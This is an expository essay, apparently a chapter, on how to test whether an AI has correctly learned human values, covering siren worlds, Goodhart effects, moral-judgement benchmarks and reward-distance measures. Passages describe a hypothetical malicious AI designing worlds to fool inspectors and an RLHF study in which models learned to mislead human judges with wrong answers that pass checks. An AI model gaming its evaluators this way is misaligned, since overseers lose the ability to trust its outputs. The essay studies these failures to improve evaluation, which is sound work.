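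Yudkowsky therefore considered appointing a *last judge*, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge could approve or veto the outcome but not change it, because a person who could change it would be deciding humanity's future for everyone else.

Yudkowsky also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would find slavery abolished and interracial marriage legal, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from the marriages. He expects any future, however good, to contain something that would horrify people today. So a judge may reject a simulated future because the inferred values are wrong or because they are right but unfamiliar.

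Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At a short distance, a person would readily agree with a conclusion about her wishes once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. If the customer moves to live near her sister, a viewer can assess that reason in a minute. But if she moves for a reason she would accept only after ten years of study, a viewer who hasn't done that study has little basis for approving or objecting.

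Approval is ambiguous too, because judges may approve of whatever flatters their own opinions. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who build such an AI with real moral caution. He would advise them to put many safeguards around their judge, because the judge might otherwise stop the AI on learning that everyone ends up an atheist. He also describes a future in which infants, each following its own extrapolated wishes, never become human adults, while their parents grieve and philosophers defend the result. He says that if he wrote down ten questions of that kind, he himself would not get all ten right. He leaves open whether a sound theory would require a last judge.

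### Worlds that pass inspection

Yudkowsky's judge sees one outcome, whereas Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, considers people searching through many possible futures for the one that looks best. He calls everything they use to assess a future their *inspection criteria*. These include their values, where they look first, how they follow up an impression, which summary statistics they use, and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. The criteria are much simpler than a whole world, so a world can satisfy all of them and still be bad.

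Armstrong's thought experiment starts with a malicious AI that has to present possible worlds honestly and then bring about whichever one people approve. Because it can choose which worlds to present, it would design a *siren world*, which is irresistibly attractive on inspection but contains as much suffering as the AI can hide there. Armstrong then points out that if such worlds are possible, an unlimited search will find them even if nobody designed them.

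He considers the reply that good worlds should be more common than siren worlds among those that pass, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery that conceals it. But a search for the highest score also favours what he calls *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil. They score well because everything in them serves to persuade the inspector, and they may be terrible in every other respect.

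In the customer's case, the testers might observe ten days of her life, read her letters and talk to her friends. In a siren future, the harm would lie outside what they examined, perhaps in a workshop in the next valley where other people labour to keep her comfortable. Testers who thought to look there would find it. In a marketing future, she tells every visitor how happy she is, and her letters are full of gratitude to the assistant. A contented woman would mostly write about other things, so the testers would score her letters lower. Investigating further doesn't solve this problem, because the testers have already seen the features that persuade them.

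According to Armstrong, adding more checks does not help either if the search continues until something passes them all. If the checks are an automatic summary, then a deeper automatic check, then a human inspection, the search favours worlds that pass all three.

### What selection does to the score

How much this matters depends on the inspector's errors. Suppose each possible world has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the inspector's score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Among a million worlds, the highest score averages about 6.9. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen world's true value is only about 3.4. The inspector has probably missed the best world, which is worth about 4.9, but the chosen world is still much better than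 one picked at random, which would average 0.

The errors could instead have a *heavy tail*, which means that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, if the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, seven errors in eight are smaller than 2, but about one in a million is greater than 100. Hardly any of a million true values exceeds 5, so the world with the largest error almost always wins, whatever its true value.

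| Worlds searched | Best score, normal errors | True value of that world | Best score, heavy-tailed errors | True value of that world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 135 | 0.04 |
| 33.6 million | 7.8 | 3.9 | 437 | 0.01 |

A longer search finds better worlds when the errors are normally distributed. When they are heavy-tailed, searching longer raises the scores but makes the chosen worlds worse, until they are no better than worlds picked at random.

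Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. They write the score as V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and ask what V averages among options that score at least t:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows, if X has a heavy tail

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → ∞ as t grows, if X has a light enough tail

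Both theorems assume that V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The first also requires X to have a heavy tail, of the kind where a large sum of two errors nearly always comes from one huge error, and V to have a considerably lighter tail. The second requires that V has no upper limit and that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, approaches zero as t grows. Neither theorem covers errors whose tail shrinks by a constant factor each time t increases by 1.

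Whether the errors are independent of true value matters as much as the tail of their distribution. Kwa and colleagues give an example with normally distributed errors that average zero at every level of true value. The inspector judges worlds outside the range from −1 to 1 perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the ordinary worlds inside it. An ordinary world worth 0 gets a score above 10 about three times in ten million. A world whose true value is above 10 has to lie more than ten standard deviations above the mean, which practically never happens. Nearly every world with a very high score is therefore an ordinary one, worth at most 1 however long the search continues. Marketing worlds seem likely to break independence in a similar way, if effort spent on persuasion is diverted from improving people's lives.

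Nobody has measured the errors people make when they judge whole futures. Kwa and colleagues ran a narrower test on two *reward models*, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests that the errors were too. But there were more than 10^2000 possible texts, so the search could have missed rare extremes. Earlier experiments had found that true quality fell as optimisation increased, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and value were dependent. A person watching a simulated world could also be affected by things that short texts don't test, such as a series of coloured flashes that Armstrong says might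 work on the human brain directly.

### Settling for good enough

Armstrong's first remedy is *satisficing*, or accepting a good enough world instead of searching for the best one. People would call a world acceptable if they thought it was pretty good, then choose at random among the acceptable ones. These would still include siren and marketing worlds, but also many more ordinary good worlds.

In the heavy-tailed example, if any score of at least 4 is acceptable, about 3 per cent of worlds pass. A random one of these is worth about 1.1 on average, whereas the best-scoring of a million is worth 0.04. With normal errors, a random world from the top 3 per cent is worth about 1.6, compared with 3.4 for the best-scoring one. By choosing at random among acceptable worlds, testers who don't know which kind of error they make give up about half the possible gain if the errors are normal, but avoid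 losing nearly all of it if they are heavy-tailed. The threshold has to stay low, because raising it to 100 in the heavy-tailed example would reduce the average to 0.03, as expected from the first theorem.

A second remedy is to search fewer worlds. Armstrong thinks a thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably no good world either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. He suggests generating the worlds from real decisions instead. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices that matter for humanity's future, such as which of 25 different AIs to switch on, produce 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million. Some of these worlds are likely to be acceptable because the choices are important, and he expects no marketing world among them because there are so few.

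That expectation depends on how rare persuasive bad worlds are. In the table's heavy-tailed column, 33 million worlds is already far too many. Armstrong adds a condition he calls crucial, that none of the 25 AIs aims to pass inspection. If one did, it would be switched on in half of the worlds.

In the discussion under the post, one reader doubted that any of this could happen, arguing that no computer can simulate whole universes, or even whole Earths, and that a siren nobody can simulate cannot seduce anyone. The reader thought a hostile AI was more likely to advertise itself as friendly. Someone replied that people might ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its own choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. That requires only one simulated future, and it is close to Armstrong's original story. The objection therefore applies to the unlimited search but not to a single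 future that a capable system has prepared for people to judge.

The same reader compared the problem to overfitting, in which a learner matches its data too closely. The reply was that the system has the wrong target, because it learns to win approval instead of to do good, and winning approval might even take less data. The reader then proposed a learner that treats each approval as a clue to what the approver was trying to achieve, and somebody posted a link to Freeman's work on inferring goals from actions. Another objection was that such a learner might identify whatever is manipulating people and infer the manipulator's goals instead of the people's.

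### When training raises approval

Experimenters can measure the gap between approval and quality where they know the right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a language model to score well with a reward model or a similar stand-in for human judgement. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

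Training raised approval in all three experiments but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
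| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a judge wrote. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the judge's first test. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed all of the judge's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

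A later study by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes how much of this came from RLHF itself. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so the language model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference experiment with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With the passages cut again but the other changes kept, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

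The critics did not repeat the human judgements or the other two experiments, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the missing passages as realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents.

The critique considerably weakens the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Its authors would be surprised if similar faults explained most of the effect on programs, although the code cut off some of those problems too. But for value learning, the flawed experiment may be a closer comparison than the corrected one. Chandna and colleagues could restore the passages because the answers were in them, and a model with access to the answers gained more by being right than by bluffing.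 A person judging the customer's new life has no passage that states what the customer wants. The corrected experiment suggests that approval and correctness can rise together when the judge has the relevant facts, so approval should be more reliable for the parts of a future that people understand well.

### Shown for a test, or chosen for approval

In Hibbard's simulator, the agent plans to maximise the utility function under test, and people see the resulting future only afterwards. If nobody used their reactions to build that function, the agent did not choose the future to win their approval, so their approval is evidence that the inferred values are right. If judges approve 90 per cent of futures that follow from correct values and 30 per cent of those that follow from wrong ones, one approval triples the odds that the values are right. A tester who began 50 per cent confident in the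 values would then be 75 per cent confident.

The same approval is much weaker evidence if the designers revise the system after each rejection and try again. If every version is wrong and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 66 per cent with three attempts and 97 per cent with ten. Somebody who hears only that a version passed after ten attempts were allowed therefore learns almost nothing, and somebody who also hears about nine earlier rejections should suspect the whole method.

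Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries and warned strongly against looking through sixteen. He thought this would be unfair because choosing among many outcomes gives the programmers influence over everyone's future. He also thought that if the first try failed, they should rethink their whole strategy before the second.

Selection can also happen inside the system. If it learns from people's verdicts on simulated futures, as some of the methods described earlier do, it may come to value whatever people approve of, so that even its first plan is chosen to win approval. Testers could keep a separate group of judges whose verdicts never reach the system or its designers, much as they keep held-out recordings. This would catch a system that had learned the quirks of particular people, but it would help less against weaknesses that most people share. In the programming experiment,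 the judges wrote their own tests, which the model had never encountered in training, and its wrong programs still passed them.

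## What can be learned by checking moral judgements on recorded events?

A recorded event is easier to judge than a simulated future, because it happened and no system designed it to win approval. Suppose a recording shows a man pushing a cyclist off her bicycle. The system infers who gained, who lost and by how much. People watch the same recording and judge the event, and the testers compare their judgements with the system's inferences.

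The result depends on whether the testers compare only verdicts or also the system's estimate of the cyclist's loss. A verdict is behaviour, so a system can predict that viewers will call the push wrong without knowing what the cyclist wants. For example, one system reverses everybody's utilities on Freeman's scale and assumes that people pursue the lowest number. If the cyclist's utility really falls from 700 to 100, this system infers a rise from 323 to 923, yet it still predicts the viewers' verdicts correctly. It therefore passes a test that asks only for verdicts, but testers who check its estimate of her loss will find a gain of 600 points and can reject it.

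Testers can check moral judgements on recorded events because they assume that people generally don't like getting hurt. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Using a recording with an obvious victim is a simple way to bring that assumption into the test.

### Setting a weight from crime videos

Freeman had guessed that harm should outweigh benefit by a factor of about 10. He wanted the factor to be high enough that the machine would leave hardly anyone worse off, but low enough that it would still try to prevent most violent crime. He would refine the guess by comparing the machine's estimates of what the victims in his crime videos lost and what the perpetrators gained.

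Suppose the machine estimates that a victim lost 600 points and her attacker gained 50. Preventing the crime would save her 600 points and cost him 50, and the machine multiplies his loss by the factor k. It therefore intervenes only if

600 > 50 × k

which means that k must be below 12. Other crimes give other limits. If five videos give limits of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 4, a factor of 11 prevents four of the crimes, while preventing all five requires a factor below 4. The designer has to decide how many crimes are "most".

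Freeman's bounded scale also limits when the machine can protect a victim. Nobody can lose more than 1,023 points, so at a factor of 10 the machine would never protect a single victim from an attacker who gained 103 points or more. Testers could discover this by showing the machine an attacker who greatly enjoys violence.

The estimate of 600 could also be wrong. As with the restaurant customer's desire for dessert, the machine may estimate victims' losses at twice their true size if it assumes that victims choose half as reliably as they do. If the victim lost 300 points, the limit should have been 6. The designer sees only the 600 and sets the factor at 11 instead of, say, 5.5. The machine then compares 600 with 550 instead of 300 with 275, but it prevents the crime either way.

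The mistake can change what the machine does in other situations. Suppose a builder starts drilling at five every morning, and the machine correctly estimates that stopping him would leave him 10 points worse off and his neighbour 80 points better off. With a factor of 5.5 it would stop him, but with a factor of 11 it lets him continue.

Agreement on the crime videos doesn't show that the factor is right, because the designer chose the factor to produce that agreement. Holding some videos back for testing helps only partly. They may give inconsistent limits on the factor if the machine doubles only some victims' losses, but they will seem to confirm the factor if it doubles every victim's losses. To find that error, testers need people's verdicts on different kinds of events, such as the early drilling. Even then, a mismatch might only mean that people don't weigh harm against benefit by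 a single fixed factor.

### Written cases

Most of the evidence about machines' moral judgements comes from written descriptions, which are easier to collect than film but already contain much of what a system would have to infer from film. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The best model averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test but only 47.9 per cent on a harder one, which the researchers had filtered to remove misleading clues. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2020 models.

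The part about well-being is the most relevant to value learning, because it trained models to produce a utility function. People wrote pairs of events and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. The model learned a utility for each event from these rankings, using the same formula as RENEW with utilities in place of log probabilities.

One model, RoBERTa-large, ranked 79.5 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues then looked at the utilities it gave to individual sentences. It gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2, but gave winning $101,000 only 14.9 and winning $101,101 only 11.5. It gave a half-full cup 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. It also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher utility than a severe car accident.

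We can tell that these utilities are wrong without a complete account of human values, because both sentences describe the same cup. Comparing them is like checking that an angle and its negative have the same cosine. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) applies this idea to models that process images and text. Its tests alter the input without changing the moral situation, so a different verdict shows that the model's judgement is unstable.

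### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a system that gives a moral verdict on any situation a user types in. The later journal version is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated white Americans. Its verdicts on unseen examples from the same collection agreed with people's 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had not trained on the collection. In the human evaluation of 1,000 cases, three people judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, which is an easier standard than matching a verdict they had written beforehand.

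Delphi could take context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. But it misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", a mistake people would rarely make.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi without asking people for new verdicts. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every right belongs to everyone, so they counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with about 105 statements (1.3 per cent), but with about 6 per cent of those about identities based on wealth or class. When they changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. They think Delphi had learned both how the world treats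 people and how people think it should treat them. A value-learning system also has to distinguish between the two, as in the case of the smoker.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the whole project. They argue that morality has nothing comparable to the measurable weight of an ox, which the average of people's guesses can come close to. They also argue that societies work out ethical views through debate, which a model of average opinion leaves out. At best, such a model imitates the people who supplied its data, as they were at the time. Many people once defended slavery, and hostility to Roma people is still a majority view in some parts of Europe.

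Their objection applies most clearly to a machine that gives moral advice. A tester can use average verdicts more modestly, as a record of what a particular group of people thought. If a system infers that those people enjoy watching strangers suffer, their verdicts are good evidence against that inference. But the objection applies again when testers treat every mismatch as an error in the system, since people may reject values that they would endorse after reflection, as Yudkowsky's last judge might.

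Peter raised the unpaid grocer as part of a broader complaint that Freeman's paper relied too much on current intuitions about means to an end. People's verdict on a recorded theft may likewise reflect both what they want and which rules they think will get it for them, and they could be wrong about the rules.

### Judging what a camera records

With video, a system has to work out what is happening before it can judge it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday life. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five possible actions and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Going to help would be cooperative, but keeping away would be safer. The right answer is to get to dry ground first.

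People chose both correctly 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may do much better, so the gap is less important now than the design of the test. The researchers removed questions that models could answer without the video. On the final test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1 per cent without the video, slightly worse than the 25.3 per cent it would have got by always choosing the same option, so a good score requires information from the video.

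Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks, and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. This breakdown helps testers because the two kinds of error need different repairs, but its accuracy depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their answers.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, found evidence that it may not. They paired 8,444 generated images with 21,977 written actions, several to an image, and asked people to rate how acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 5. One image shows a concerned older person outdoors in the daytime with someone who looks overheated. Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky in writing, but people who saw this image rated it as neutral. For about 82 per cent of the actions, raters said the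 image had influenced their judgement, alone or together with the text.

The models often described the image in their explanations, but removing it rarely changed their ratings, even when the explanation seemed to depend on it. Every model scored about 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect. A tester who looked only at that score would have missed how often the models misordered actions for the same image. When the researchers compared pairs of these actions whose average ratings differed by at least a point, the models ordered only 53 to 62 per cent of the pairs correctly, and guessing would get half right.

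Removing the image is a simple way to test whether a verdict depends on the recorded event. Leaving out captions that might give the answer away also helps, and *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) did so with 1,264 photographs labelled as morally wrong or not. But a model can use an image without it being clear which part matters. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), existing tests that combine images and text don't control visual and contextual details systematically enough to find out.

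These experiments test only part of what value learning requires. Neither *EgoNormia* nor *MM-SCALE* includes people's estimates of what anyone gained or lost, which is what Freeman's machine would infer. A system could learn that pushing cyclists is unacceptable without being able to estimate how much the fall hurt a particular cyclist.

### When people disagree

ETHICS leaves out most cases on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues had several people label each case and discarded those with low agreement. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, but kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. People in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the data. Annotators in India agreed with the labels in the everyday morality test 93.9 per cent of the time, so some differences remained even among supposedly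 clear cases.

Filtering out contested cases gives the testers a more reliable answer key, but the score then applies only to cases that people find easy. If the testers keep contested cases, the answer key will sometimes differ from the population's majority view. Suppose 70 per cent of the population thinks an action is wrong, and the testers use the majority verdict of three people chosen at random. In about 22 per cent of such cases, at least two of the three will belong to the minority. A system that always gave the population's majority view would therefore score only about 78 per cent on these cases.

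A better approach may be to have the system predict how people will divide. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 contested cases and tested whether models' uncertainty could distinguish them from clear ones. Three models scored between 56 and 69 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. A machine that will act on what it infers should be more careful when people disagree, so this is a serious weakness.

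People may also disagree about an event when they agree about who gained and who lost. For example, some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others regard it as a duty. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) describe a person's moral theory as a set of weights on the welfare of other people, such as relatives, friends and strangers. They propose that children infer these weights from the decisions and judgements of adults.

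Suppose a recording shows a manager giving a job to his brother, who gains 40 points of welfare, instead of to a better-qualified stranger, who loses 60. A viewer who thinks the manager should count both men equally gets 40 − 60 = −20 and disapproves, while one who thinks he should count his brother double gets 80 − 60 = +20 and approves. A system could estimate both men's welfare correctly and still disagree with either viewer. Testers should ask people separately who gained, who lost and whether the manager acted wrongly. Otherwise they can't tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake about what the men want or from a different view of how to weigh their interests.

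The weights also change over time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that someone who comes to care about one member of a group may start to value the whole group more. They point to attitudes towards same-sex marriage, which changed considerably within a generation. So testers who reuse old verdicts may be comparing the system with views that many of the people who gave them no longer hold.

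### Cases the system has already seen

A high score means less if the answers were in the system's training data. Delphi's training data included the short everyday cases from ETHICS, so its verdicts on them would be a poor test. Jiang and colleagues report that the data didn't include the long everyday cases or the other parts of ETHICS.

A system can score much higher on a test than it would on new cases if some of the test cases were in its training data. Suppose 200 of 300 test cases were, and the system gets all of them right, along with 70 of the 100 new ones. It scores 90 per cent overall but only 70 per cent on the new cases.

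Removing exact copies might not be enough. Talat and colleagues note that the same Reddit forum supplied all or much of the material for three of the collections behind Delphi, one of which builds on another, so two cases can describe similar quarrels in different words. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on a thousandth of its examples, so many of the test cases can't have needed much moral knowledge beyond what the underlying language model already had.

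Testers could film new events after training has ended, but they can't arrange real assaults and would have to use actors. A capable system might then correctly infer that nobody was hurt and fail the test for that reason. Unpublished recordings of real events would avoid this problem, though they are harder to obtain.

### What 300 events without an error show

Suppose the testers avoid all these problems and the system judges 300 recorded events without an error. If the events are independent and the system's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The testers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit at approximately 3/n after n events without an error.

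The limit applies only to events of the same kind as those in the test. If the 300 clips come from 30 street fights, with ten clips of each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent events, and the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. If the testers left out contested cases, they have learned nothing about how the system handles them. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events with no errors.

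Delphi's public demo shows how much the choice of cases matters. The 92.8 per cent came from cases in the same collection as the training data, whereas visitors to the website could type anything. According to a Carnegie Council article, they found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also said it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for your own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the original data underrepresented questions about costs and benefits, such as genocide for the greater good.

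A value-learning system will encounter some events that no test can sample. For example, nobody has recordings of how people treat each other after a machine has reorganised their town, so 300 correct judgements about street fights can't be used to calculate a limit on the system's error rate in that situation.

### Looking for gross errors

Failing on a clear case can be decisive, although passing proves little, and such failures are easy to look for. Suppose a tester is 90 per cent confident that a system is sound, and that a sound system would misjudge a clear case once in 1,000 tries and an unsound one once in ten. A single error multiplies the odds that the system is unsound by 100, so the tester's confidence that it is sound falls to about 8 per cent. Ten correct answers would raise that confidence only from 90 to about 96 per cent.

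Testers can use this approach without agreeing about difficult moral questions, because they can choose cases where nearly everyone gives the same answer, or pairs of cases where the answer shouldn't change. They should also invite people to try to make the system fail, because random samples may contain few of the unusual cases that Delphi's visitors thought of. An error in such a case is a good reason not to let the system act, even though it doesn't show which part of the system is faulty.

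Evidence used to repair the system can no longer test it independently, as with Freeman's crime videos after they had been used to set his factor. Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 queries from Delphi's public demo, collected people's corrections to its answers and trained an improved version on them. The new version disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent. Those statements did not come from the demo, so they were a fairer test than the queries would have been. To test the new version independently on demo queries, the testers would need new questions from visitors.

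## Can a test be tried first on agents whose values are known?

Nobody has an independent specification of people's values, but experimenters can write one for an artificial agent. They choose a utility function, build an agent that pursues it, and give a value-learning system data on the agent's behavior. Then they compare the function the system infers with the one they chose. Several experiments already described were *known-value tests* like this, including the simulation of Alice and her deadline.

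Experimenters can also use this set-up to evaluate the tests themselves. They can build some learners that work and others with deliberate faults, such as one that reverses everybody's wants, then run every test on both groups and count how many faulty learners pass. For example, they can measure how often people approve of simulated futures when the inferred values are wrong, which a tester who relies on that approval needs to know.

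### When do two utility functions count as the same?

Comparing the inferred reward function with the known one is difficult because different reward functions can represent the same preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks any behaviour. And if all the rewards are tiny, a reward function is numerically close to its negative, which ranks behaviour in the opposite order.

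Researchers have usually avoided the problem by training an agent on the learned function and watching what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can mislead. Say a woman likes apple tart best, then ice cream, then cheese, and the system infers tart, then cheese, then ice cream. An assistant trained on either ranking orders the tart. If the tart runs out, the assistant trained on the inferred ranking orders cheese, which she likes least. The method can also fail a correct function, because the agent's training may go wrong.

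Gleave and colleagues instead compare the functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes the effect of potential shaping, the kind of change that made the café customer seem to love arriving and hate leaving. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the standardised reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

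The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a woman is either at home or in the café, she values only staying in the café, and γ is 0.5.

| Move | True reward | Learner A | Learner B |
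|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the café | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves the café | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Stays in the café | 4 | 3 | −4 |

If every move counts equally, the standardised true rewards are −0.5, 0.5, −2.5 and 2.5. Learner A's are exactly twice those, so the correlation is 1 and A's distance is 0. Learner B's have the opposite signs, so its distance is 1. This is true even though B's unstandardised numbers differ from the true ones by only 8 points in total, compared with 16 for A's. An assistant that followed A would take the woman to the café and let her stay, while one that followed B would never let her stay there.

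A *pseudometric* is a distance that can be zero between things that aren't identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this as the property that makes such measures suitable for comparing reward functions. It is a drawback for value learning, though, because EPIC ignores the fact that Learner A has doubled the strength of the woman's wants. Testers of a scheme like Freeman's would have to check the scale separately.

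### Does a small distance guarantee good behaviour?

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong function:

loss ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K depends on how well the tester's sample of moves covers the moves the trained agents would make. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a sample spread evenly over every possible move could need a K of 40,000. If γ is 0.99 and the rewards are about 1 point, the limit is then 64 million times the distance, so only an extremely small distance would guarantee anything. In practice the measure does much better than this worst case.

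*STARC* objects that EPIC fails to ignore one kind of change that doesn't affect behaviour, which is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. The two sets of rewards for the man's bus trip differ in this way, so EPIC would generally treat them as different. STARC measures use the actual transition probabilities to average over each action's outcomes, so they give a distance of 0 between the two sets. They also provide upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss, and Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither under their definition of loss.

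Both answers about the bus are correct, because the two measures compare different things. The distance of 0 is correct until the timetable changes. After that, the functions lead to different choices, and a tester using EPIC, which ignores the timetable, would have seen the difference in advance. But according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), ignoring what can happen leads EPIC to evaluate learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

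### A reward that looks perfect on the data

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, called Mirage, to defeat their own measure. In their maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall. An expert has no reason to go there, but Mirage assigns a higher reward there than at the goal.

They compared Mirage with functions produced by real learning methods. One method learned from direct ratings of moves and another from comparisons between sequences. A third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a reward function and an imitator side by side. The last column gives the true score of a new agent trained on each function. Scores nearer zero are better.

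| Reward function | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, expert and random moves | Score of new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from ratings | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned with an imitator | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's moves, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, so a tester who used only those recordings would prefer it to every learned function. But an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as any in the table. A learned reward can therefore have almost no error on the data and still produce terrible behaviour, because an agent optimising it seeks out the places where the reward is too high. Adding random moves exposed the fault because some of them came near the spot where Mirage's reward is too high. In a town full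 of people, random moves would be unsafe and unlikely to reach every such place.

The imitator trained alongside the learned reward function scored −5.05, slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. The function was poor, but this became clear only when a new agent learned from the finished function alone. Testers should therefore not rely on the behaviour of an imitator trained alongside the inference to judge whether a system has inferred someone's values.

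The two better functions still worked when the researchers moved the wall. New agents trained on them with the wall in its new position scored −6.30 and −5.04, compared with −6.59 for the true reward. This is good evidence that the functions had captured the goal and not just the route, though a program that knew the true reward had supplied all the functions' training data.

### A driving test for robots

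Reading out a whole reward function may be impractical, so Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a short examination that any robot could take, much as drivers do. They count a robot as aligned to within ε if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε in every state s

V\*(s) is the most reward that any behaviour could get from state s under the human's reward function, and V(s) is the reward that the robot's behaviour gets from s under the same function.

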